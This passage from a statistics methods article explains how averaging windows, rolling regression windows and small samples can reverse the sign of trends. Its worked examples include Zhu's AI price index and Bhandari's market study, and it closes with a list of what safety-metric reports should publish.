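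*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) cites HiBayES, a software framework for hierarchical (multilevel) Bayesian models of AI evaluations. Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a stated range of plausible values, and the choice of prior can matter a great deal with three or four families. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses non-Bayesian methods for its evaluation tool, evalstats, but notes that Bayesian ones have advantages in small samples. With so few groups, the safest approach is to try several priors and report whether the sign stays the same.

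### Predicting the effect of averaging

An analyst can also work out in advance what averaging should do. A model fitted to single steps implies a slope for every window:

slope = sum of (m − |h|) × Cxy(h) / sum of (m − |h|) × Cxx(h)

Here Cxy(h) is the covariance between X and Y measured h steps apart, Cxx(h) is the same covariance for X with itself, and h runs from −(m − 1) to m − 1. The weight m − |h| is the number of pairs in a window that lie h steps apart.

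For the constructed run, a model that treats all steps as independent predicts a slope of −0.5 at every window, but the 12-step slope is +0.6. A model with a slow part that changes level every 12 steps predicts +0.6 if the windows line up with those changes, and about +0.46 over all starting points. An observed slope near either value would support the explanation of two time scales.

Bhandari makes such predictions for the strength of direction (how clearly some series move before others), not for the sign of a slope. In a simulated system that changes quickly, summing every five periods reduces this strength to 11% of its original value, and summing every ten reduces it to 1%. In a slower system, summing every two periods raises it to 119%, but summing every ten reduces it to 28%. An effect that fades in weekly figures may therefore still be real in daily ones.

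In Bhandari's study of 26 financial markets, the fitted linear model predicted that weekly data from crisis periods would keep 17% of the strength found in daily data at the shortest time scale, but the observed share was 49%. The model had probably missed something that lasts for several days, which would have been hard to notice without a prediction to compare with the result.

### A price trend that changed sign

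A recent index of AI service prices is a practical example of these problems. It doesn't measure safety, but it includes results for several averaging windows, and their sign depends on the window.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates how prices change for a fixed level of capability. The regression is

log price = a + b × capability + month effect + error

and the month effects trace the price of an equally capable model over time. Because the value of b drifts, Zhu fits the regression to a rolling window of months, keeps only the change between the last two, moves the window forward by a month, and adds up the changes. The window here is a stretch of data for a regression, which is not quite an averaging window, but the choice of length raises the same questions.

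The price per completed task multiplies the price per token by the number of tokens a model needs to finish a task. Its yearly change, in log points, was as follows:

| Window | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | +0.49 | +0.79 |
| 13 months | −0.92 | −0.48 |
| All months in one regression | – | +0.31 |

Both versions show prices rising with the shorter window and falling with the longer one. The earlier version said the price per task "stopped falling". The later one, from November 2026, concludes that the data can't establish a decline. Its figure of +0.31 has a 95% interval from −0.61 to +1.45, or anything from a 46% fall in a year to a more than fourfold rise. The intervals for the other two windows also include zero.

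The earlier claim was too strong even on its own figures. The resampling estimate for the 7-month window was +0.47, with an interval from −0.45 to +1.39. Zhu had committed beforehand to using the longest window that left at least 12 monthly values in both the per-task and the per-token series. This rule kept the result from influencing the choice of window, but 11 monthly changes were still too few to determine the sign.

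The opposite signs also don't show that the window length caused a reversal, because the two series cover different months. A 13-month window uses up 12 months before it yields a first change. In the earlier version, the 13-month series therefore runs only from March to August 2026, while the 7-month series starts in September 2025. If the two agreed from March onwards, prices in the 7-month series would have had to more than double in the first six months, rising by about 0.83 log points. That seems a lot, but only a comparison over the same months could rule it out.

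Another weakness of the task data is that the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. About two thirds of the per-task observations rely on a count taken later, so the index can't show whether a given model's token use per task rose or fell.

The estimated trend in price per token, by contrast, kept its sign across windows. The earlier version tried windows of 7, 13 and 25 months, each with and without an adjustment for the provider, and all six estimates were negative, from −0.41 to −0.76. The main estimate in the later version is −0.51, a fall of about 40% a year, with an interval from −0.89 to −0.11. The average posted price of the models on sale, however, rose by 0.07 log points a year. Newer models offered more capability at similar prices, so holding capability fixed, a form of standardisation, turned a small rise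 into a large fall. The change of sign best supported by Zhu's data therefore comes from the mix of models, not the window.

Zhu also moved the end of the main period from August to July 2026. August was the only month with prices collected live instead of from archived pages, and 462 of the 3,208 models appear only in that month. Dropping August was reasonable, but Zhu had already published results that included it, so the revised figure should appear beside the original.

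### What to publish

For outsiders to repeat the test on a safety metric, a report needs to include:

- each measured value, with its training step or date and the number of replies behind it
- the amount of safety training, or whatever else is supposed to explain the metric, at the same steps or dates
- the group of each unit, and the versions of the model and of the grader
- the windows, starting points and groupings planned in advance, with the date of the plan and of any later change
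- every slope calculated, including those with the unwanted sign, with its standard error and the method behind it
- the program that turns the individual values into the headline figure
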